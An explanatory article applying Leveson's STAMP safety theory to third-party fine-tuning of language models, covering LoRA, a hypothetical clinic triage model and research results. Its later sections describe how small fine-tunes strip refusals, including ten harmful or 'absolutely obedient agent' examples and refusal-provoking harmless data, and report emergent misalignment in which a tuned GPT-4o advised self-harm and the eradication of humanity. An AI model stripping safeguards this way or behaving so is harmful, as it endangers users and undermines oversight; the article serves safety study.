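# Third-party fine-tuning as a change to an AI system's control logic outside the developer's oversight

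## Safety as control, and what fine-tuning is

Third-party fine-tuning is the further training of an artificial intelligence model by someone other than the organisation that built it. A hospital might retrain a general language model on its own discharge letters, or a hobbyist might download one and retrain it to write in the voice of a fictional character. The training alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, and can change behaviour that the original developer had tested and meant to keep. Chemical plants and spacecraft have had accidents that began in a broadly similar way, when one part of a system changed and the people responsible for the system's safety did not know about the change or did not work out its effects. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes),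 an accident theory with a vocabulary for such changes.

### Accidents as a loss of control

In most older theories, an accident is a chain of events in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and harm follows. Leveson, who works in MIT's aeronautics department, accepts that this model suits simple machines and physical breakage, but argues that it misses accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

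One of her examples is a batch chemical reactor in England. A catalyst flowed into the reactor and started a reaction that gave out heat, which cooling water carried away through a condenser. A computer operated the valves for both the catalyst and the water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and held its settings. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air. Nothing had broken, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

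In STAMP's terms, the plant did not enforce a safety constraint, which is a condition on a system's behaviour that must hold to avoid harm. Here the constraint was that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst flows to the reactor. STAMP treats every accident as inadequate enforcement of a safety constraint, which may result from a broken part, a bad design, a bad instruction or a manager's decision.

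Enforcement happens in a loop. The computer is the controller, and the valves and reactor are the controlled process. Opening or closing a valve is a control action, and the signals from the plant's sensors are feedback. The controller contains a control algorithm and a process model. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for analysing hazards with STAMP, defines the control algorithm as the decision-making process that determines the controller's control actions. The process model is the controller's representation of the controlled process, which here includes which valves are open and how much water is running.

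The rule and the picture of the system's state can go wrong separately. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered sensor noise as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The rule to shut off the engines after landing was fine, but the software had a false picture of the craft's state. The reactor's computer, by contrast, followed a bad fault rule exactly.

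A control action can be unsafe in more ways than being the wrong command. The reactor lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* lists these ways for each valve. The computer may fail to open the water valve while the catalyst valve is open, or open the catalyst valve when no water is flowing. It may also take the right action too late, or stop before the valve has fully opened. Reversing each unsafe action gives a constraint on the computer, such as "must not close water valve while catalyst valve open".

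A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be or contain a model of the system, and be able to find out what state the system is in. Leveson takes these four conditions from Ross Ashby's 1956 work on cybernetics, the study of control and communication. The model can be tiny, since a thermostat needs little more than the current and desired temperatures. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) equates the goal with the safety constraints that the controller has to enforce. On that reading, the reactor's computer could act through its valves and observe through its sensors, but it failed the first condition because nobody had given it the constraint that tied water to catalyst.

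### From the legislature to the valve

The computer controls the valves, but it is also a controlled process, because a human operator starts and stops it. Operations managers write the operator's procedures, and company management sets policy and budgets for those managers. Regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts constrain the company, and a legislature is at the top. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback about whether they hold. This feedback comes from problem reports, audits, incident reports and, when those fail, accidents. Leveson calls this arrangement a safety control structure.

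A downward line in a control structure represents authority, but the *STPA Handbook* warns against assuming obedience, since operators sometimes ignore instructions and feedback that exists on paper may never arrive. The structure doesn't need to include a regulator. Leveson requires that responsibility for safety be spread appropriately across the whole structure, and she would prefer that companies carry it because they directly control design and operation. When several controllers share one process, their duties may overlap or leave a gap. Standards can take years to write, so when technology moves quickly, the lower levels have to supplement or adapt the standards they receive.

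Leveson draws two of these hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development, but safety in flight depends on both development and operation. The manufacturer therefore has to tell airlines what operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and the airlines have to report back on how the aircraft performs. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson's most recent statement of the theory, ties three management terms to the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions assigned to it, and accountability runs at least partly through feedback. A court may need a different sense of responsibility from this engineering one. Leveson wrote in 2004 that STAMP would probably be of little use in lawsuits because it does not assign blame to a particular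 person or group.

### How a control algorithm goes bad

STAMP's classification of control flaws has an entry for algorithms that do not enforce the constraints they should. In Leveson's wording of 2004 it divides as follows:

1. "Flaw(s) in creation process"
2. "Process changes without appropriate change in control algorithm (asynchronous evolution)"
3. "Incorrect modification or adaptation"

The reactor's fault rule belongs under the first heading, since it was wrong from the day someone specified it.

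Asynchronous evolution, a term from the French researcher Jacques Leplat, means that one part of a system changes and the others do not keep up. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, and it was lost shortly after its first launch. The designers of heart pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie still in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to fit the devices in children. Leveson, who writes in her 2026 article that "accidents usually follow some type of change", adds the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown the plant's catalyst to be inert towards ethylbenzene, a liquid that operators used to warm the reactors, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests.

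The third heading covers machine-run algorithms that are "inadequately modified by maintainers", in the words of Leveson's 2011 book, and human-run algorithms that drift through habit and adaptation. Her nearest example is SOHO, a solar observatory in space that controllers lost contact with in 1998. Someone had made a functional change to the procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes, and the operators did not hear about it. Leveson files the case under asynchronous evolution, though. The headings overlap because a modification in one place is an unmatched change for everybody who still relies on the old behaviour.

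In this scheme, the designers also know about the maintainer. Leveson says that the maintenance group should receive the hazard analyses and the reasoning behind the safety features at the end of development, and that the assumptions of the original analysis must stay on record where later maintainers can retrieve them. The *STPA Handbook* classifies the flaws slightly differently. It separates a bad specification from a bad implementation of a good one, and groups later problems under "changes or degradation". For security work, it adds the possibility that an adversary introduced the flaw on purpose.

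### How fine-tuning works

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, often many billions of numbers, are stored in large grids called matrices. The developer first sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, then usually trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This refusal training is one of the model's safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning starts from the developer's weights and changes them by training on new data, while the network's design stays the same.

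In the supervised form, the new data consists of example prompts with the answers the model ought to give. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of examples, $x$ for a prompt and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of its answer. Training software computes how probable the current model finds each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, then nudges the weights to make that token more probable, and repeats. The sum runs over the supplied examples only. No term in it holds the rest of the model's behaviour in place.

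Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts, but no example answers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a procedure in which the customer writes a grader, a program that gives each response a numerical score. During training, the system samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the guide's example, a model learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. One grader checks whether the verdict (yes, no or needs review) is correct, and a second uses another language model to rate the explanation from 0 to 1. Each counts for half the score.

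Updating every weight, known as full fine-tuning, is expensive, and it leaves the modifier with a new file as large as the original model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added, but adding $BA$ can change $W$ in at most $r$ independent directions. In practice, a constant scales $BA$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

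For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 in total. The full matrix holds 16,777,216, so LoRA trains about 0.8% as many values. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to only two kinds of matrix and cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, while a hundred full copies would take up 35 terabytes. A modifier can distribute the small file alone, or add $BA$ to $W$ and distribute a model that looks ordinary and is the same size as the original. Anyone who still has $B$ and $A$ can subtract their product to recover the original.

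For typical jobs, LoRA gives up very little performance compared with full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on models of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did as well on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, provided it covered all the network's layers, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of its small matrices. In reinforcement learning it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information a score carries. At one bit per response, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for an eight-billion-weight Llama model has about three million trainable values. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, puts LoRA's computing needs at roughly 67% of those of full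 fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods perform equally well, they leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

A person who holds a model's weights can also edit them directly to remove its refusals.

### Two routes and three actors

A model's developer is the organisation that trained and first released it. A modifier is anyone else who alters the model, and the result is a derivative model. A modifier can produce a derivative model in two ways.

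In hosted fine-tuning, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. With OpenAI's service, the modifier uploads training data, chooses settings, starts a job and uses the resulting model through the same API as any other OpenAI model. OpenAI is closing this service, according to its *Deprecations* schedule. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

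The other route starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. The modifier may do the training on its own hardware. Often a host platform is involved, meaning a company that stores and distributes models, rents out training or runs models for others without having built them. Hugging Face stores and distributes models. Thinking Machines rents out training through a service named Tinker, and its *LoRA primer* advises customers on settings, such as using a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) about ten times larger than full fine-tuning would need. The labels describe what a company does with a particular model, so the same company can be the developer of one and the host platform of another.

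| | Hosted fine-tuning | Fine-tuning an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training data | Modifier | Modifier |
| Who runs the training | Developer | Modifier or host platform |
| Who holds the new weights | Developer | Modifier, and any host platform that stores them |
| Who runs the derivative model | Developer | Modifier, host platform, or anyone with a copy |

When a model's weights are open, one party can modify the model, another can modify the result, and so on, without any of them having to contact the developer.

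## Whether a fine-tune changes the control algorithm or the thing being controlled

A modifier who retrains a model may never think of the work as a change to a safety system. The argument that it can be one has three premises:

1. A deployed model chooses actions that affect some process.
2. The model's weights determine how it chooses.
3. Fine-tuning changes the weights.

Fine-tuning therefore changes a control algorithm. In Leveson's scheme, whoever fine-tunes the model is in the position of a maintainer who alters an automated controller, but usually lacks the hazard analyses that a maintainer should receive.

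In a hypothetical example, a company that runs medical clinics fine-tunes a language model on 5,000 transcripts of its receptionists' calls. The tuned model then answers the clinics' phones and decides which callers reach a nurse. The safety constraint is that it must pass on every report of chest pain. The receptionists kept their calls short, so the model learns to do the same. Sometimes it deals with a caller's first request and ends the call without reporting the chest pain that the caller also mentioned.

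The training data could produce this fault without anyone intending it. Suppose 40 of the 5,000 transcripts mention chest pain, and in 10 of those the receptionist transferred the caller by pressing a key, so the transcript shows only a goodbye. Those 10 transcripts would train the model to end calls it should transfer, and the 4,960 without chest pain would train it to be quick.

### Which models are controllers

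Whether a deployed model chooses actions depends on the system around it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA, STAMP's hazard analysis method, to three AI systems that leave people very different roles. One sets the insulin doses of an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose. Another estimates the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies and alerts a clinician, who decides on tests and treatment. The third is an image generator that artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

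The insulin system is clearly a controller. The sepsis system is a harder case, because influencing something is not enough to control it. The *STPA Handbook* describes control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with supervision of and authority over whatever is being controlled. In one of its examples, a high-temperature signal causes a controller to switch on a fan, but the signal is still only feedback.

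A language model can meet this description without having an inner purpose. The handbook counts an aircraft's brake unit as a controller, although its responsibilities are little more than braking on landing and preventing skids. The clinic's model also has a narrow responsibility, sorting callers, and a control action, transferring them.

By contrast, a model that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to correct and sign does not choose actions in the sense that the argument needs, however much it is fine-tuned, because the doctor decides what goes out and uses the draft as information for that decision. Its errors can still cause harm, for instance if fine-tuning makes it leave allergies out of the drafts and the doctor relies on those drafts. An analyst would then record the fine-tune as a cause of wrong information reaching the controller, here the doctor. According to the handbook, mistakes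 about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results, since a scenario that the analyst misses among the control actions tends to turn up among the feedback problems.

A model can do more than advise even when a person handles the last step. The sepsis model only advises, because the clinician looks after the baby whether or not an alert sounds. But the clinic's nurses see only the callers the model transfers, and nobody reviews the calls it ends, so its choice to end a call is final.

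### What the weights contain

The weights do not determine the model's choice alone. The probability that the model takes a certain action can be written as

$$P_{\Phi}(a \mid s, d, u)$$

where $a$ is the action, such as transferring the call, and $\Phi$ stands for the weights. The caller's words so far are $u$, the company's standing instructions are $s$, and $d$ is any documents that the company's software supplies. The control algorithm is the whole rule that turns $s$, $d$ and $u$ into probabilities. Fine-tuning replaces $\Phi$ with new weights, which changes the rule even when every input stays the same. So the argument survives if it claims only that the weights help to determine the choice.

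The weights may also hold more than an algorithm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows the process model and the control algorithm as separate boxes, but a language model's weights are not divided this way. Fine-tuning might teach the clinic's model a rule (end the call after dealing with the first request) or a falsehood (chest pain after exercise is a pulled muscle), and the same matrices would store both.

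Simpler controllers raise the same difficulty. The *STPA Handbook* treats the tuning numbers in a common type of industrial controller as beliefs about how the process responds. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, treat a new set of these numbers for a water heater as a change to the controller's configuration. The label makes no difference to the caller with chest pain, because either flaw can lead to the same missed transfer.

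That fine-tuning changes the weights is true by definition, and it holds for LoRA too, since the tuned model runs on the corrected matrices. What remains open is whether a particular change affects a safety constraint. Diemert and Weber sort changes by this test in self-adaptive systems, which alter their own behaviour as they run. One part, the managing system, adjusts another part, the managed system, which does the work and may contain controllers of its own. They distinguish four types of change:

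- Type 0 changes do not affect any safety-critical function.
- Type I changes come from a fixed list of options, each of which engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Type II changes also come from a fixed list, but each option is safe only in certain conditions.
- Type III changes come from no fixed list, or from options that nobody can show to be safe at design time, so the system has to assess each one as it runs.

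The water heater is Type II. Its only hazard is overheating, but Diemert and Weber still found eight unsafe control actions and twelve ways they could arise. In one case, the managing system detects a change in water flow too late and selects the wrong settings. Changing a controller is therefore a control action one level up, and it can be unsafe in the same ways as any other control action.

The clinic company has roughly this relation to its model, although it is a separate organisation and not part of the same product. Its fine-tune is closest to Type III, because nobody listed the possible results of training on 5,000 transcripts and showed that each was safe. For Type III changes, Diemert and Weber tell analysts to ask whether a fail-safe setting might arrive late or not at all. A fine-tuning job has no fail-safe setting unless someone adds one. The company probably thought of the job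 as Type 0, a change of style, and only experiments can show how often that assumption is wrong.

### The model inside the controlled process

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the AI as part of the process being controlled. The controllers are people, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service. Their understanding of the process may be wrong about the AI's goals, capabilities or past behaviour, or it may become outdated when the AI changes through continued learning or a model update.

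Barrett and colleagues' arrangement extends to a customer who retrains the model, though they do not discuss that case. Suppose the developer is the controller, and its process model comes from testing the model before release. A fine-tune that nobody reports to the developer changes the controlled process, so the developer's process model no longer matches what the clinic runs. Leveson would call this asynchronous evolution, and it puts the developer in the position of SOHO's operators.

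The worked example in the same paper resembles the clinic. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag suspected bomb threats to a human officer. The agent chooses what to flag, but Barrett and colleagues place it in the controlled process because they are analysing the people who oversee it. Those people can upgrade the agent by fine-tuning it or changing its instructions. Fine-tuning is therefore a control action in this example, and the paper lists an unnecessary update that leads to errors in other situations among the unsafe control actions.

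These placements are compatible, because an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process, like the reactor's computer. Barrett and colleagues accept this, but they left AI controllers out of their study to keep it simple. The same fine-tune therefore has a different description and a different remedy at each level of the clinic's hierarchy.

| Controller | What it controls | What the fine-tune is | Remedy |
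|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Which callers reach a nurse | A changed control algorithm | Restore the constraint in the model, or enforce it from outside |
| Clinic company | The model that answers its phones | A control action | Check the transcripts, and test the tuned model before using it |
| Developer | The model in customers' use | An unannounced process change | Report changes to the developer, and monitor the model in use |

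The developer's row assumes that the developer can still act on the model. If the clinic company runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the developer may have no control action left. In that case, the developer does not meet one of Ashby's conditions for control, the ability to affect the system, and the clinic company is the nearest controller above the model.

### The missed call at two levels

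The *STPA Handbook* builds an unsafe control action from five parts: a source, a type, the control action, a context and a link to a hazard. In the clinic's case, with the model as the controller, the tuned model (source) does not provide (type) a transfer to a nurse (control action) when the caller has reported chest pain (context). The hazard is that a person who may be having a heart attack gets no clinical assessment. The context must state the actual condition that makes the action unsafe. "When the model misjudges the caller" would be wrong because it gives a cause of the unsafe action instead.

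The next step is to ask why it might happen. Fine-tuning could contribute in at least four ways:

- Short example calls taught the model to end a call after dealing with one request, which is a flaw in the control algorithm.
- The transcripts taught it to associate chest pain after exercise with a pulled muscle, so its process model of the caller is wrong.
- The tuned model asks fewer questions. When a caller reports "a tight feeling up here", it never finds out where the feeling is, and the feedback that it needs does not arrive.
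- The model does choose to transfer the call, but fine-tuning has altered the wording of its command, and the phone software does not recognise it. The handbook classes this separately, as a control action that nothing carried out.

At this level, the remedy is to make the constraint hold for each call. The company can correct the transcripts so that every transfer appears in the text. It can also install separate software that transfers any caller whose words match a list of chest-pain terms, whatever the model does. Finally, it can test the constraint with scripted calls, which works much better than listening to a sample of ordinary calls. If 0.8% of callers report chest pain, as in the transcripts, and the tuned model misses one such report in ten, a reviewer who listens to 200 random calls has about a 15% chance of hearing a miss. Thirty scripted calls that all mention chest pain would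 have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one.

If the developer is the controller, the unsafe control action is instead that the developer does not suspend the tuned model when it is failing to pass on reports of chest pain. The causes now lie in what the developer knows and does. It may not know that the clinic company retrained the model, or it may know but still rely on tests of the original. The company may not report the missed callers, because its records show short calls that ended normally. Or the developer may receive a complaint and blame the phone software.

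The developer's own procedures may also be at fault if they require tests before release but none after a customer changes the model. Traditional safety engineering has had a similar weakness. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that it treated the decision to deploy as the critical point and gave later updates less scrutiny. This habit works less well for general AI models, partly because users can adapt them after deployment.

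The developer's remedies are to learn about changes and to manage them. Leveson asks for monitoring that detects changes and reports them to the higher levels of control. She adds that safety management may have to limit the types of changes people can make, while leaving as much flexibility as possible. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing change. In their chat-monitoring example, the supervisors sample both flagged and unflagged messages and compare the flags with what they learn about threats from other sources. The clinic company could likewise review calls the model ended, check them against later ambulance records, and send the results to the developer.

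Even with good reporting, the developer would have a limited view. McDermid and colleagues contrast the developers of general models, who mostly assess capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, with traditional engineers, who assess hazards in a particular setting. They give the example of an electric car motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Analysing the motor for every possible use is harder than analysing it for the design being built. A developer with thousands of customers faces this problem on a much larger scale. It could know accurately how reliably its models follow instructions, but the chest-pain constraint comes from the clinics' work. The clinic company is therefore in the best position to state it, regardless of who is ultimately accountable for the model.

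### Other ways to customise a model

Companies also adapt models without fine-tuning them. In the notation above, some of these methods change the inputs or the available actions without changing $\Phi$.

A system prompt, which corresponds to $s$, is text that an application's operator places before every conversation. The clinic company could write "transfer any caller who mentions chest pain" and leave the developer's weights unchanged. An analyst following the *STPA Handbook* would treat that instruction as an input from a higher controller, separate from the control algorithm. Prompts are not necessarily safer than fine-tunes. Barrett and colleagues warn that adding one keyword to a prompt could cause an agent to flag too much, or reduce its accuracy overall. But a person with access can read a prompt, and deleting it restores the earlier behaviour.

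Retrieval supplies $d$ by searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's input, where they serve as part of its process model. An outdated guide to urgent symptoms in the clinic's document collection could misdirect calls with no change to the weights. Leveson describes a comparable fault, in which a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite it carried were lost because of a typing error on a load tape, which held data for the attitude control software. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each group thought another was doing so.

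Tools are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as looking up a patient's record or transferring a call. Adding a tool enlarges the set of possible actions $a$ and can turn a drafting model into a controller. The model that writes discharge letters becomes a controller if the hospital lets it send them without a doctor's signature.

Model merging does change $\Phi$, by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing models. If a LoRA fine-tune turned a matrix $W$ into $W + BA$, then an equal average of the tuned and original models contains $W + \tfrac{1}{2}BA$. The merged model's behaviour need not lie halfway between theirs. Merging is as much a change to the control algorithm as fine-tuning is, but it uses no new training data, so an auditor has no equivalent of the 5,000 transcripts to check.

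Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. If the student is an existing model, distillation is a form of fine-tuning in which the teacher generates the example answers. The student can acquire the teacher's behavior without containing any of its weights.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
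|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Until someone replaces the model | The modifier, and the developer if it hosts the training |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | While the operator keeps sending them | The operator, and whoever runs the model |
| Retrieval | The documents in the input | While they stay in the collection | The operator sees the collection; whoever runs the model sees the passages sent to it |
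| Added tools | The available actions | While the software offers them | The operator; whoever runs the model sees the requests, but perhaps not their effects |
| Merging | The weights | Until someone replaces the model | Whoever did the merging, and anyone who can compare all the weights |
| Distillation | The student's weights | Until someone replaces the student | Whoever trains the student; the teacher's developer sees the queries if it runs the teacher |

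These methods also interact. The clinic's system prompt may still contain the chest-pain instruction after fine-tuning has made the model less likely to follow it, and a reviewer who read only the prompt would find nothing wrong.

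## What fine-tuning changes that the modifier did not intend

The clinic company probably regarded its fine-tune as a change of style. Since 2023, researchers have tested such assumptions by fine-tuning a model for one purpose and measuring its behaviour in unrelated situations. They have mostly checked whether the tuned model complies with harmful requests that the original refused, and whether it gives harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions.

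### Refusals lost to harmless data

Most later work starts from an October 2023 experiment that Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that received a 5.

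Two of the training sets, Alpaca and Dolly, are general collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further. Safety weakened unevenly across categories of harm, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

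A handful of harmful examples did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful instructions with compliant answers, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised the harmfulness rate to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama. Ten other examples, none of them harmful, taught the models that they were an "absolutely obedient agent" and raised the rates to as much as 87.3% and 72.1%. These were simulated attacks, but a well-meaning modifier's large dataset can also contain a few bad examples by accident. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) mixed 100 harmful examples into each of two harmless datasets. After fine-tuning on either mixture, three open-weight models of seven or eight billion weights complied with more than 93% of harmful requests.

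Fine-tuning without any harmful examples still caused losses, though smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset for writing database queries and tested it with Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions. The original model complied with none of them, and the tuned model complied with 12.4%, or about 41. The model's score on database queries rose from 97.5 to 100 and its score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, from 86.45 to 86.40, so a modifier who checked only the task and general ability would have seen an improvement.

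Other groups have found little or no loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four open-weight models of one to eight billion weights on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs, then less common. By the fifth epoch, both eight-billion-weight models were close to where they had started. Only the smallest model ended up more harmful on average. A four-billion-weight Qwen model, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers (27%), became safer on most of the tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three models of three to eight billion weights on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, none scored above 1.13 on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

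Hosted fine-tuning has also produced mixed results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that fine-tuning two small open-weight models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets made them substantially more harmful in every case. But when they trained GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's service, it became safer than the original model. They attribute this to safeguards OpenAI had built into the service.

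Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Two of these groups trained the same eight-billion-weight Llama model on the same set of school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues measured a rise in harmful answers from 1.5% to 7.6%, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a rise from 5.1% to 6.9%. They used different harmful prompts, automated judges and training settings, and their figures differed even for the original model. In these experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data has raised the rate of harmful answers by anywhere from zero to about 30 percentage points, and a modifier cannot predict the size of the rise from the subject of the data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, training on summaries of chat conversations did more damage than training on database queries or mathematics.

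### Why harmless data can do this

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) groups the proposed causes of weakened refusals after fine-tuning into those that concern the model and those that concern the data. In the model, refusal training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small fraction of the weights, so that a modest change undoes it. Fine-tuning may also move the model back towards behaviour from its much larger original training. In the data, the new examples may resemble the ones that taught the model to refuse, or have features that override what it learned.

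Fraser and colleagues separated the effect of the data from the effect of training itself. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the same model trained on the original answers. Updating the weights therefore does limited damage to safety by itself, and most of the damage comes from content or formats that are new to the model.

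*Safety Offset Learning* attributes these changes more specifically to what each example trains the model to stop doing. If the original model would refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, training on a helpful answer to that request pushes the model towards complying. If the push generalises, the model also complies with harmful requests.

To test this, the researchers rewrote harmless instructions so that the original model would be more likely to refuse them, and left the harmless answers unchanged. An automated content filter flagged none of the examples. After training on them, the eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 2.82 for harm on AdvBench, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. The other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, scored 2.56 and 2.08.

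The effect grew with the size of the push. The researchers made four versions of a 100-example dataset with identical answers, varying only how strongly the instructions provoked refusal:

| Share of instructions the original model refused | Harm score after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training a model to follow harmless instructions it used to refuse is not always enough to make it comply with harmful ones, though. In another experiment, the researchers inserted four alarming keywords into each harmless instruction. When they scattered the keywords, the original model refused 91% of the instructions, and after training it complied with 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. When they put the same keywords at the end, the original model refused 94%, but the trained model complied with only 5% of the harmful requests. Their explanation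 is that a model can learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place without changing its other refusals, whereas scattered keywords force it to refuse less in general. They trained each version only once, but a fourteenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Since they designed this data to weaken refusals, the scores do not estimate the risk of an ordinary fine-tune. But a well-meaning modifier could create the same conditions. If the clinic's model refuses to discuss painkiller doses, the company might train it on hundreds of calls in which a nurse answers such questions properly. Each example would be accurate and harmless but would push the model from refusal to compliance. A filter that checks only for harmful content would pass them all. A developer that hosts the training could instead estimate each example's effect on refusals, as Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *GradShield*.

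The damage seems to be shallow. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tuned model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the pathway from that representation to a refusal. In the paper's experiments, 100 harmless examples could be enough for safety to collapse while general ability declined only mildly. A disrupted pathway would explain why so little training repairs the model. Zhang and colleagues restored refusals in the open-weight models with a single example of a refused request, repeated for ten epochs. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts, and harmful compliance returned to 0% with almost no loss in task performance. The repair takes little data and training, but the modifier has to know that the model needs it.

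### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals still does little harm until someone asks it for something harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect that does not depend on such a request, and they published a later version in *Nature* in January 2026. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with vulnerable code. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. None of those prompts concerned programming. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

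How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for producing interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate for questions of this kind, but neither figure describes everyday use, because the questions invite revealing answers.

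Betley and colleagues also trained models on control datasets. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), broad misalignment did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code requested for educational purposes, so vulnerable code in the answers is not enough to cause the effect. An assistant that supplies a flawed program helps a teacher who asked for one to show a class, but harms a customer who trusted it to write a working program and was not warned of the flaw. A model therefore learns different behaviour from the same answer depending on the request, and a modifier who reviews only the answers in a dataset could miss this.

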